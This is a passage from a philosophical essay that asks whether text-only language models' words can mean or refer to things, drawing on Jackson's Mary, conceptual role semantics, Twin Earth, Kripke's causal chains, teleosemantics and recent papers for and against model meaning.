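The philosopher Frank Jackson pressed the question of how much description can convey with a thought experiment from the 1980s. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she learns every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, including exactly what happens when someone sees a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees red for the first time. Jackson argued as follows:

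1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colour.
2. When she leaves, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore, some facts are not physical facts.

Daniel Dennett rejected the second step. He thought people underestimate what it would mean to know every physical fact, and that Mary might not be surprised. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice, because she would already know how blue and yellow things would affect her. This shows that Mary could identify a colour by its effects. It is harder to settle whether she would have known beforehand what those effects feel like, and most people's intuition is that she wouldn't.

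Others accept that Mary learns something but deny that it is a new fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that she gains abilities. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it at a glance, and no lecture could have given her these abilities, just as no book can teach someone to ride a bicycle. Critics reply that someone could know what a particular shade is like while looking at it, even if they could not imagine or recognise it a minute later.

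A different reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Just as Lois Lane can believe something of Superman but not of Clark Kent, Mary may already know about a certain brain state but think of it as "this experience" only when she has it. If so, the physical description left no fact out, but reading it did not enable her to think about the experience in this new way. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and came to think that all facts are physical.

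Mary also starts with more visual experience than someone born blind. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that many scientists count black, white and grey as colours, and that in good light Mary sees them with her cones, the same cells other people use to see red. If she could work out what red looks like, she might be extending an experience she already had, so it wouldn't follow that someone who had never seen anything could do the same.

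The replies disagree about what Mary gains, but her case separates three things that people often combine under "knowing what red is". Before she leaves, she knows more facts about red than anyone else. She can also refer to red, since her correct predictions about tomatoes are about their colour. But she arguably does not know what seeing red is like, which a small child can know without learning the science or even the word.

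The participant who thought polar bears were black knew only some of the facts about colour and had no experience of it. But the participant could be wrong about the colour of polar bears only if their word "black" referred to black, just as Luke could be wrong about Peano only if his word referred to Peano. Ratings and sorting tasks mostly measure factual knowledge. Mary could have filled in the questionnaires of Xu and colleagues before she left her room, and predicted sighted people's answers perfectly. A text-only model that did equally well would show that text contains the facts about how people rate smells and colours, but would leave open whether anything looked red to the model.

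## Is a word's meaning just its place among other words?

A text-only model has never seen anything red, so it may lack part of the meaning of "red". It is harder to say what it lacks for "justice", "seven" or "and". Nobody learns these words by looking at what they stand for, and what people know about them seems to be largely how they connect with other words and thoughts.

*Conceptual role semantics* extends this idea to every word. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines it as the view that the meaning of a word or thought is its role in someone's perceiving, thinking and deciding. If the view is right and text contains enough of these roles, a system that recovers a rich enough structure has already recovered much of what words mean.

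### Roles in reasoning

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed an early version of this view in the 1950s by comparing words to pieces in a game. A bishop is a bishop because of how the rules of chess let it move, whether it is wood or plastic. According to Gauker (2025), Sellars explained meaning through the rule-governed moves and transitions that an expression takes part in. Some lead from one sentence to another, such as from "this is red" to "this is coloured". Others lead from perception into language, or from language into action, as when a driver sees a traffic light, thinks "that's red" and brakes. Gauker complains that Sellars never clearly explained what these moves and transitions are.

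Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, writes that to talk about concepts is to talk about roles in reasoning. Someone who calls Leo a lion is committed to Leo being a mammal, and has to withdraw the claim if Leo turns out to be a cephalopod. Understanding "lion" means knowing, in practice, what follows from calling something a lion, what would justify it and what would rule it out. So nobody can have only one concept. Brandom contrasts this with a map, on which a dot can stand for Cleveland whatever the other marks stand for.

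Block is more interested in what goes on in a thinker's head. One reason for his view is that people learn some words only in groups. Students of Newton's physics find no definition of "force" or "mass" that avoids the theory's other terms, and they learn all the terms together by solving problems. Harnad thought that a learner who follows such circular definitions never reaches meaning, but Block thinks that using the terms skilfully in relation to one another is a large part of understanding them.

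Words can define one another only if the sentences connecting them are enough to tell their meanings apart. "Force equals mass times acceleration" would still be true if "mass" and "acceleration" traded meanings, because multiplication works in either order. Other sentences distinguish the two words, such as "a ball has the same mass whether or not it is speeding up."

### Stamps, zinc and the octopus

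Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They object that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. "Aphid-sized accordion" refers to nothing that exists, but people understand it. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be clear glass, or larger than a house, or a pheromone if intelligent ants had a postal service. People would recognise all of these as stamps without having thought of them in advance, because a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered.

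The example shows that knowing the word isn't the same as having a picture of a stamp or a list of stamps. It is weaker evidence that reference doesn't matter, because "something one attaches to a letter" picks out stamps only if "letter" already refers to letters. Similarly, Lewis's detective could introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" by a description because the words in the description already referred to things.

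Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might contain conceptual roles. Human thinking produced the text, so a learner may be able to work back from the text to the thinking, much as measurements of the moon's path can support a theory of gravity. They cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the spot where a zinc ion belongs. This is good evidence that a learner can recover something its data leave out. But AlphaFold recovered a gap of the right shape, and its prediction would also suit any other metal that fitted the gap equally well.

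Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some words but not others. They do not claim that models have all of human meaning. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, just as people lacked part of the meaning of "water" before they knew its chemical composition. On this view, the gap that Bender and Koller described is a difference of degree.

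Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suspects that even people who say models have only syntax would agree with much of this if pressed. Models clearly handle relations such as the one between buying a car and buying a vehicle, and the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call that meaning.

Brandom's version also requires that whoever makes a claim take responsibility for it and owe reasons to anyone who challenges it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, nevertheless propose Brandom's theory as a foundation for understanding language models. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, replies in effect that the models use meaning that is not their own, because they are not answerable for what they write. A chatbot can give reasons on request and withdraw a claim, so it follows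 the pattern of the practice. But no pattern in text can settle whether it bears any responsibility, because that depends on its standing among people.

### How far does a role reach?

What the theory implies about text-only models depends on what counts as part of a role. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block distinguishes "short-armed" roles, which stop roughly at the skin, from "long-armed" roles, which extend to things in the world. Block's own version uses short-armed roles, while the philosopher Gilbert Harman favoured long-armed ones. For Harman, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in seeing red objects, and a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action.

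Even a short-armed role, as Block describes it, includes signals from the eyes and commands to the muscles. A text-only model has neither, so it could share only the part of the role that links symbols with other symbols. That part may be nearly the whole role of "and". It also covers some of the role of "red", such as red being closer to orange than to green, but not any connection with seeing.

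We can credit a text-only model with everything meaning requires only under a theory in which meaning consists of relations among symbols. Rapaport (2002) defends such a theory against Searle in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, arguing that a word's meaning for the system that uses it is its role in the system's complete set of expressions. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz offers a recent version in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. Inside a model, each word is a point with a position relative to the others but no content of its own, and yet the model learns to talk. This supports the claim that relations are enough for talking, but it doesn't answer Searle, because his thought experiment already assumes a room that talks perfectly without understanding.

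Block doubts that Harman's theory differs much from one that treats reference separately. If a long-armed role includes whatever connects "Aristotle" with Aristotle, then it can be divided at the skin into a short-armed role, inside the person, and a connection to the world, which a theory of reference would describe. On either theory, relations among symbols would be only part of the meaning of "Aristotle".

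### If one link changes, does everything change?

Suppose Ann infers that an animal is dangerous from the fact that it is a tiger, and Ben doesn't. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "tiger". The words they connect with "tiger" then differ in meaning too, and eventually so does every word they use. This consequence is called *holism*, and it makes disagreement puzzling. If Ann says that tigers are dangerous and Ben says that they aren't, he isn't denying what she said, because his word means something else. Block points out in *Holism, mental and semantic* that changing one's mind becomes equally puzzling, since the sentence one rejects no longer means what it did when one accepted it. A language model would be an extreme case. Each training step slightly shifts almost all its parameters, so all its words might change meaning millions of times before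 anyone used it.

One reply is that only some inferences contribute to a word's meaning. "Chase" might mean "try to catch", whatever else people believe about chasing. But Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate inferences that hold because of meaning from those that hold because of facts. Counting too few inferences can also give different words the same role. If we count only those that seem to follow from the definition of "cat", such as that a cat is an animal, and leave out purring, "cat" has the same role as "dog". As with the railway maps, a structure with few relations is likely to have symmetries, which means that some of its parts can be swapped without changing the structure.

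Block prefers to treat two people's meanings as more or less similar, rather than as either the same or different. On this view, Ann and Ben mean nearly the same thing by "tiger", which is enough for them to disagree about tigers. Degrees of similarity are easier to accept now that researchers can measure how alike the patterns inside two systems are. Image and language models, for instance, agree much more on broad categories than on details. Nobody has said how similar two roles must be for two speakers to share a meaning, but many useful concepts have vague boundaries, so holism seems to be an awkward consequence of the theory rather than a fatal one.

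### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 objection is more serious, because it applies even when a word plays exactly the same role for two people. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth would have had the same sensations of the liquid and drawn the same inferences about it. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, arguments like this have persuaded many philosophers that the content of most ordinary thoughts depends on things outside the thinker.

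*Externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's history and surroundings. The networks trained on Manhattan's streets and on drains with the same layout were a similar pair, because their words played the same roles but referred to different things, if they referred to anything.

A long-armed theory can distinguish the two speakers' roles because those roles include connections to different liquids. But it must also specify which connections count. Block describes a traveller from Earth who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". The liquid the traveller sees and touches is XYZ, but on Putnam's view the message is false. Harman answered that a word's role depends on what the speaker normally uses it for.

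In his own reply, Block divides meaning into two factors, an internal role and a reference. The word "I" shows how the two can be related. Everyone uses it by the same rule, that it refers to the speaker, so it refers to different people depending on who says it. Similarly, the role of "water" might be to refer to whatever liquid fills the local lakes, which could be H₂O or XYZ. The role would then determine how the reference depends on where the speaker is, but not the reference itself.

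A text-only model could learn a good deal about such rules from what people write about water and about imaginary cases. But a rule determines a word's referent only when combined with particular surroundings, and no rule in the model can supply those surroundings.

### Could meaning do without reference?

*Internalists* deny that a word's meaning depends on anything outside the speaker's mind, and some deny that reference is part of meaning at all. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, hold that words are instructions to the mental systems people use to think and plan. On their view, people can refer to things, but words on their own don't. They point out that a sentence about the previous emperor of Kansas and his new mixtape makes sense, although no such emperor exists.

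They also imagine two men, John and James, hunting each other. One could say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event can be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that the sentences reflect how people think rather than what the event was like. An externalist could reply that there were two chases, one by each man.

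When discussing Twin Earth, Baggio and Murphy mainly cite other critics, including Noam Chomsky. Chomsky observed that a cup of water becomes tea when someone dips a tea bag into it. If tap water contained exactly the same substances because the water company had filtered it through tea leaves, people would still call it water. What people call water therefore depends on their purposes as well as on chemistry. This is a good objection to the claim that "water" simply means H₂O. It is a weaker objection to externalism, because the two cups differ in where the liquid came from, which is also a fact about the world outside anyone's head.

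If internalism is right, a model's lack of contact with coconuts is no reason to deny that its words mean something. But Baggio and Murphy don't think this helps language models, which they say lack the mental systems that words instruct. Whether models lack these systems depends on what is inside them, and Baggio and Murphy offer little evidence about that. They accept that a model's text can be about electrons in a weaker sense, so that readers can judge whether it is true, even if neither the model nor its words refer to electrons.

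### Numbers and "and"

Mathematics is the best case for the view that structure is enough. In 1965, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf imagined two children who learn arithmetic from different definitions of the numbers. One learns that each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 17 contains 3. The other learns that each number is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 17 contains 16 but not 3. The children agree on every sum. Benacerraf thought there was no fact about which definition was right, and concluded that numbers are not objects of any particular kind. *Structuralists* about mathematics hold that the number 3 is just a place in a structure, the one after 2 and before 4.

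The whole numbers from 0 upwards also have no symmetries. Only 0 has no number before it, 1 is the number after 0, and so on, so the structure identifies each number without an anchor. Newman's objection is much weaker here, because a structuralist accepts that any endless series in the right pattern can serve as the numbers, whereas seven pebbles in the pattern of a railway are not a railway.

Structure doesn't settle everything in mathematics. The equation x² = −1 has two solutions, i and −i, and replacing every complex number a + bi with a − bi swaps them while keeping every sum and product correct. If a number is only its place in the structure, it is hard to say what makes i and −i two numbers rather than one.

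It is also not obvious, for people as much as for models, what makes a learner's symbols fit one structure and not another. Block recounts a puzzle of Saul Kripke's about someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. The person may have made a mistake in addition, or may have given the correct answer for a different function, which they call "+" and which matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers. Looking at more answers doesn't help in general, since any finite list fits many functions.

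The role of the word "and" seems to consist of two rules: one may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and one may infer either part from "A and B". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that these rules give the meaning of "and" and that language models follow them. But an electrical gate whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure. They argue that the rules concern "and" only if A and B are claims that could be true or false, and they deny that a model's sentences are such claims.

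A gate that computes "and" when "on" means true computes "or" when "on" means false. The small logical language on which Wu and colleagues trained their network has the same symmetry. People generally assert what they take to be true and act on it, and this gives evidence from outside the pattern about which of their words means "true". The argument against language models therefore depends on whether anything they do counts as asserting.

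AI systems now prove major theorems, which shows that they have mastered the roles mathematical terms play in proofs. On a structuralist view, those roles are most of what there is to understand about the terms. But proving theorems doesn't show that a system can connect "seven" with seven apples on a table, or that knowing a word's role would be enough to understand "water", which names a substance rather than a place in a structure.

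### Could there be meaning without structure?

Jerry Fodor persistently criticized conceptual role semantics. According to his *atomism*, the concept DOG refers to dogs because it has a reliable causal connection with them, and no particular link to other concepts is necessary. Someone could in principle have the concept without believing that dogs are animals.

Fodor argued that a sighted person and a blind person can share the concept of water although they recognise water differently, so they must share a connection to the same stuff. Block replies that a two-factor theory can account for this too, since it counts both conceptual role and reference as parts of meaning. The example still shows that reference can stay the same while roles vary.

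Another of Fodor's arguments, made with Ernest Lepore, is about how concepts combine. People who hear "rattling snake" infer danger, but they might not infer it from either word alone. If meanings were roles, the meaning of the phrase might not follow from the meanings of its parts, and it would be hard to explain how people understand phrases they have never heard. Block answers that the inference to danger either isn't part of the meaning or is part of the role the two words have when they occur together.

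Atomism has to explain mistakes without appealing to structure. If a coyote at dusk makes someone think "dog", and a thought is about whatever causes it, then DOG refers to both dogs and coyotes at dusk, and the thought was correct. Fodor's solution was that coyotes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do. Breaking the connection between dogs and these thoughts would also break the one between coyotes and these thoughts, but not vice versa.

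Fodor thought that a mind needs some machinery to refer to things. To think about protons, for example, people need instruments and a theory that connects the readings with protons, but any theory that makes the connection is enough. On this view, meaning would depend on having some structure, but not on any particular one.

A device with a single signal comes closer to having no structure. A smoke alarm reacts to any particles that scatter its beam of light, so both smoke and steam set it off, and neither connection depends on the other. By Fodor's test, its signal is about particles in the air, and steam from a shower does not cause a false alarm. People call the alarm false because they know the device is meant to detect smoke. For a signal without structure to be about smoke, something else, perhaps the device's purpose, would have to make responding to steam a mistake.

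Brandom would not count the alarm's signal as a concept. A parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees red things sorts them correctly, but it doesn't treat anything as following from what it says. The disagreement with Fodor is partly about whether "meaning" is reference or understanding. Reference may need very little structure, but it is hard to see how anyone could understand a word without knowing anything that follows from it.

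People often refer to things they know little about. Putnam said that he knew exactly the same about elms as about beeches, apart from their names. Swapping the two would have left the rest of his beliefs unchanged, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. The knowledge that distinguished the two trees belonged to other people, such as botanists, whose word he was using.

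## Can a system trained on text inherit or acquire reference?

Putnam could refer to elms by relying on what other people knew about trees. Language models also get their words from people, many of whom have seen elms. If words can keep their reference when they pass into a model, its sentences have meaning even if the model doesn't understand them, as the writing on the Linear B tablets does. If training can make a model's inner states about things in the world, the model is more like the clerks who wrote the tablets. If neither happens, its sentences may be as meaningless as the marks on the jar from Asine.

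### How a name passes from speaker to speaker

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people often refer to someone they could not describe well enough to pick out. For example, a person can text about Peano without knowing enough to distinguish him from other mathematicians.

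Kripke suggested that names work in two stages. Someone first fixes what a name refers to, as parents do when they name a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, so that a speaker at the end of a long chain refers to the person who was named, even if they don't remember where they heard it. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from did. If someone hears about Napoleon and decides to call their pet aardvark Napoleon, the name doesn't refer to the emperor when they use it for the aardvark.

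Kripke's account has trouble with names whose reference changes by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood this and applied the name to the island. He meant to use the name as others did, so the account seems to imply that it should still refer to the mainland. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source is now the island.

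In Putnam's 1981 version of the ant example, an ant crawling across the sand leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, nothing connects the line to him, and the likeness is a coincidence. The ants' sentence is likewise unconnected to Peano, because it lacks the chain of speakers and writers that links Luke's sentence to him.

### Extending the chain to a model

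Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a chain of this kind may also run through a model's training, because people used the words in the training text to refer to things. The history of the word "Peano" leads back to Peano even if nothing in the text reveals this. Luke could not have worked out that history either, and he wrongly believed that it led to the man who proved incompleteness. If they are right, a model's words can refer without the model discovering what they refer to, so the limits on what text reveals don't prevent reference.

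In one thought experiment, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that he refers to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person with wants of his own, which may be why we count him as a member of our speech community.

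Whether a model belongs to a speech community may depend on whether it can have the intention Kripke requires. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. An implicit tendency to follow other people's usage may be enough. They leave open whether models have even that, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

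Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to explain how a model could refer without intending to use names as others do. Koch assumes that models have no mental states at all, so something else has to do what the intention does in people. People usually say a familiar name automatically, so for later uses it seems enough that they haven't decided to use it for something else. But when they first learn the name, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others do. An intention does this in people, and Koch holds that the design of the training does it in a model, because training makes the model use words as they are used in the texts.

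A model writing a story may well call an aardvark Napoleon, so training doesn't guarantee that a name keeps its referent. But human novelists do the same, and the story usually makes the new use clear.

Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds of things. Someone might introduce "gold" as a word for whatever substance certain samples are made of, and others could then pass it on like a name. The same may be true of "money" and even "point guard", a position in basketball. In Koch's adaptation of Evans's proposal, the information a model associates with a name would be data about which words occur near it, and the main source of those data is still the person people were writing about.

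### What a word's history leaves unexplained

Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth, and not to Twin Earth's XYZ, because only H₂O figures in the word's history here. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, accepts this explanation but thinks it depends on which alternative is considered. Explaining why one thing is so rather than another requires citing a difference between them. His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis when two people without syphilis don't, but not why he has it when another patient with untreated syphilis doesn't.

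Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. All the water people have ever drunk or talked about contained oxygen, so oxygen figures in the word's history as much as H₂O does. People may defer to chemists, but chemists don't use "water" only for pure H₂O. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and their usage varies even in the laboratory, where ordinary water will do for a warm water bath but the exact isotopes matter in some experiments. Ostertag doubts that anyone could defer to the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen consider unnecessary.

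This is a strong objection to the claim that causal history alone fixes reference, but it applies to people as much as to models. The first speakers presumably wanted a word for the stuff they drank, which would explain why the word never meant oxygen. If so, they fixed its reference long before models existed, and a child who learns the word today doesn't have to fix it again. A model might not have to either. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

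Koch wrote that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that some of those texts record people looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a text-only model can't do. This shows that Koch overstated the similarity, but Koch's argument needs only the referents to stay the same. Luke's use of "Peano" was also very different from that of Peano's friends.

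Green prefers to start from a distinction by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone might utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which the verb, but not what either means. Austin called this a *phatic act*. A speaker who also knows that the sentence means "the dog barks" performs a *locutionary act*, and one who asserts that the dog barks performs an *illocutionary act*. Green argues that words keep their standing meaning even in a phatic act, which is why people can say something true without knowing what they have said. If dust settled into the same letters, there would be no words, because grammar would have had no influence on where the dust fell.

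Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have standing meaning. Emily Bender and other critics argue that a model's text has no meaning because no communicative intent lies behind it. On Green's account, these critics confuse what the words mean with what a speaker means by them. His argument also covers words such as "every" and "perhaps", which nobody introduced by naming something.

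However, sensitivity to grammar can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a community's language had the same words and grammar as English but different meanings, and its members happened to write exactly the same texts as we do. A model trained on their texts could be identical to one trained on ours, and so equally sensitive to grammar. If the two models' words mean different things, it must be because the texts came from different communities. Green's account therefore also seems to need some kind of inheritance.

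In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler agrees that a model's words can refer, but denies that they do so through Kripke's chains. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant meant by his sentences. Wheeler thinks training uses people's writing in the same way, as data about sequences of words. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. These answers are weak evidence, because they repeat published descriptions and aren't based on inspecting the model.

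Wheeler proposes that a machine's words get their reference from its designers' intentions. A thermostat intends nothing, but when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" it can be right or wrong, because its designers built it to show the temperature. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel, share an email account, and each get automated messages from their bank. In each message "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

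The emails are a good example of reference passing through a machine. But if neither customer had filled in a form, the bank's intentions would not determine which Samuel a message was about. Similarly, designers who have never heard of Peano may want their model to answer truthfully about him, so they must rely on the training text to determine whom "Peano" refers to. Wheeler accepts that the text matters. He thinks an exact copy of a model that came into existence by accident, without training on anything people wrote, would not say anything true. His disagreement with Koch is therefore mostly about whether the route from text to answer counts as one of Kripke's chains.

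### Acquiring reference through training

If a model's words inherit their reference, they refer even if nothing inside the model tracks what they stand for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) focus more on the model's inner states. Harnad's grounding problem was about symbols, but neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a vector could be about anything without someone to interpret it.

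In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding": a connection to the senses and movement, to other words, to what speakers have in common, to a body of knowledge, or to things in the world. They argue that only the last is relevant to the problem of how a language model's words could refer to anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but thinks that the problem remains unsolved.

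For an inner state to represent something, they require two conditions:

1. The state has the right kind of causal and informational connection to the thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The second condition explains why it is an error when steam sets off a smoke alarm, since the alarm's function is to detect smoke. *Teleosemantics* is the view that a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. Such functions don't require a designer. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped our ancestors survive. Learning can similarly select inner states by keeping the ones that lead to success.

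A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. People write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is, so a model state that depends on those sentences carries information about Australia, much as a newspaper does. The second condition is harder to meet. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied especially on preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people prefer true answers, the training keeps inner states that help the model get facts right.

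*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also says that some models could meet the conditions in limited domains without preference training. The Othello network may be an example. Pretraining kept its encoding of the board because the position of the discs determines which moves are legal, and the network could hardly have predicted moves so well without that encoding.

### Is predicting text the only function?

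A state inside a model could have the function of tracking cities or discs even though pretraining rewards only text prediction. Evolution rewards only reproduction, yet hearts have the function of pumping blood, because a part's function is its own contribution to the overall success. If a state improves prediction by tracking which city is the capital, tracking the capital could be its function.

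The objection is more persuasive if it concerns what the state tracks. Sentences about capitals usually agree with the facts, so a state that tracks what people write about capitals will be nearly as useful as one that tracks the capitals themselves. The two differ only when people are wrong. The table gives three imaginary cases in which someone asks for the capital of Australia, and shows which answer each kind of training would favour.

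| Case | Pretraining favours | Preference training favours |
|---|---|---|
| The texts and the raters are right | Canberra | Canberra |
| Most texts say Sydney, but the raters check | Sydney | Canberra |
| Most texts are right, but the raters believe it is Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |

In the second case, preference training favours the true answer because it is true, which supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. In the third, it favours what the raters believe, so one could argue that preference training gives states the function of tracking people's approval rather than the truth.

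Mistakes by raters don't settle the matter, because something can fail to perform its function. Frogs snap at small dark pellets as well as at flies, but many philosophers think the frog's visual signal represents flies, or at least food, since that is what made snapping worthwhile. Others think it represents only small dark moving things. Supporters of teleosemantics have argued about this case for decades. The same difficulty arises for a model's states, which could represent what is true or only what people write or approve of.

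How much the truth contributes to a model's training is partly an empirical question. Ratings depend largely on the facts when raters check answers carefully, but much less when they judge by confidence and style. The case for acquired reference is therefore stronger for some subjects than for others, even within one model.

Preference training also comes after pretraining has formed most of a model's inner states, but this is probably not a serious problem. Feathers seem to have evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth or display, and acquired a new function when natural selection kept them because they helped animals fly. Training could likewise give an existing state a new function by keeping it for a new reason. But it would have to affect that particular state, and preference training may hardly affect a great many of a model's states.

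*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about the world, and say that this is probably not enough for understanding. The smoke alarm suggests they are right to be cautious. If a function and a flow of information are enough for a signal to be about something, the alarm's signal is about smoke, yet nobody supposes that the alarm understands fire. The result would still matter, because the model's states would be about something even if nobody interpreted them.

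### Does meaning need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all of these routes in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models lack those intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore, what language models produce has no meaning.

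Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think her statement is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret it differently.

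The example concerns a choice between two standing meanings of "bat". To extend the argument to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English but about footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the attitudes this requires can be implicit, as in children.

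Much of their case for the second premise concerns how models work, and parts of it are doubtful. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever it means. This is true only at the model's input, where each piece of text gets a fixed vector. Later layers combine that vector with information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite 2019 research in which BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses.

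Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the type of network used in language models can learn from proteins or brain scans, so such a network can't detect whether its data are language. This type of network can learn many things, but that is little evidence of what a particular network contains after training on English. Similarly, a newborn's brain could learn Swahili or English, but an adult's brain contains only what that adult has learned.

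A model picks its words partly by chance, so it may contradict itself when asked the same question again. When it does, there is better reason to doubt that a stable belief lies behind its answers. Sita also chooses freely among ways of giving directions, but all of them express the same belief about which train to take.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention may cover more cases than they want. On their definition, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate something if her thought explains what she says. Researchers can test for similar relations in networks. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the location represented in their taxi model, its directions changed accordingly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the altered state wasn't a thought about a location, because it wasn't about anything. But Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute this, so the second premise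 is secure only if Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument fails.

### Photocopies and borrowed words

Even if models have no intentions, copies are a problem for the first premise. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, has a meaning although the copier has no intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that a model's output may have a derived meaning in a similar way. A model doesn't copy whole texts, but its training makes it sensitive to whether a reader could understand a text.

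Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Carson's text has meaning, because Carson had the relevant intentions and the copier preserves the text. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. They argue that a model would have turned out exactly the same if the people who wrote its training text had used the same sentences with different meanings. They conclude that the model is sensitive to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligibility, rather than to intelligibility itself.

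A photocopier fails this test too. If Carson's words had meant something else, it would have produced the same pages. A process can therefore preserve meaning without being sensitive to it, and the test doesn't distinguish models from copiers. They differ in a more relevant way, because a copier reproduces an author's sentences while a model writes new ones. No author meant anything by a new sentence as a whole. But its words and grammar could still have their standing meanings, which together could determine what the sentence means, as they do when a person says something new.

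Ambiguity remains a problem because a model that writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" may have no intention that settles whether the sentence is about a fruit or a bird. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the surrounding text or the model's own vectors will usually settle it. Green suggests that sometimes nothing does, and that this is acceptable because people also say ambiguous things without noticing. If they are right, the lack of intentions would leave only some of a model's sentences without a definite meaning.

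Inheritance alone doesn't explain how a new name introduced by a model could refer. An AI system that constructs a new mathematical object, for example, might give it a name nobody has used before, so the training text would contain no earlier uses from which the name could inherit its reference. Koch thinks a model could introduce a name by description, and that the name would then refer if the words in the description already did.

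Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models seem to write meaningful sentences because readers engage in a kind of pretence. On their account, readers treat a sentence as if a competent speaker had produced it and give it an *ersatz meaning*. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats, it makes sense to think of the animal, since an answer about cricket bats would be useless. Readers can learn true things this way. The explanation is plausible for marks left by ants in the sand, but that doesn't show that readers are also pretending when they read a model's output.

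### Five positions, and what they disagree about

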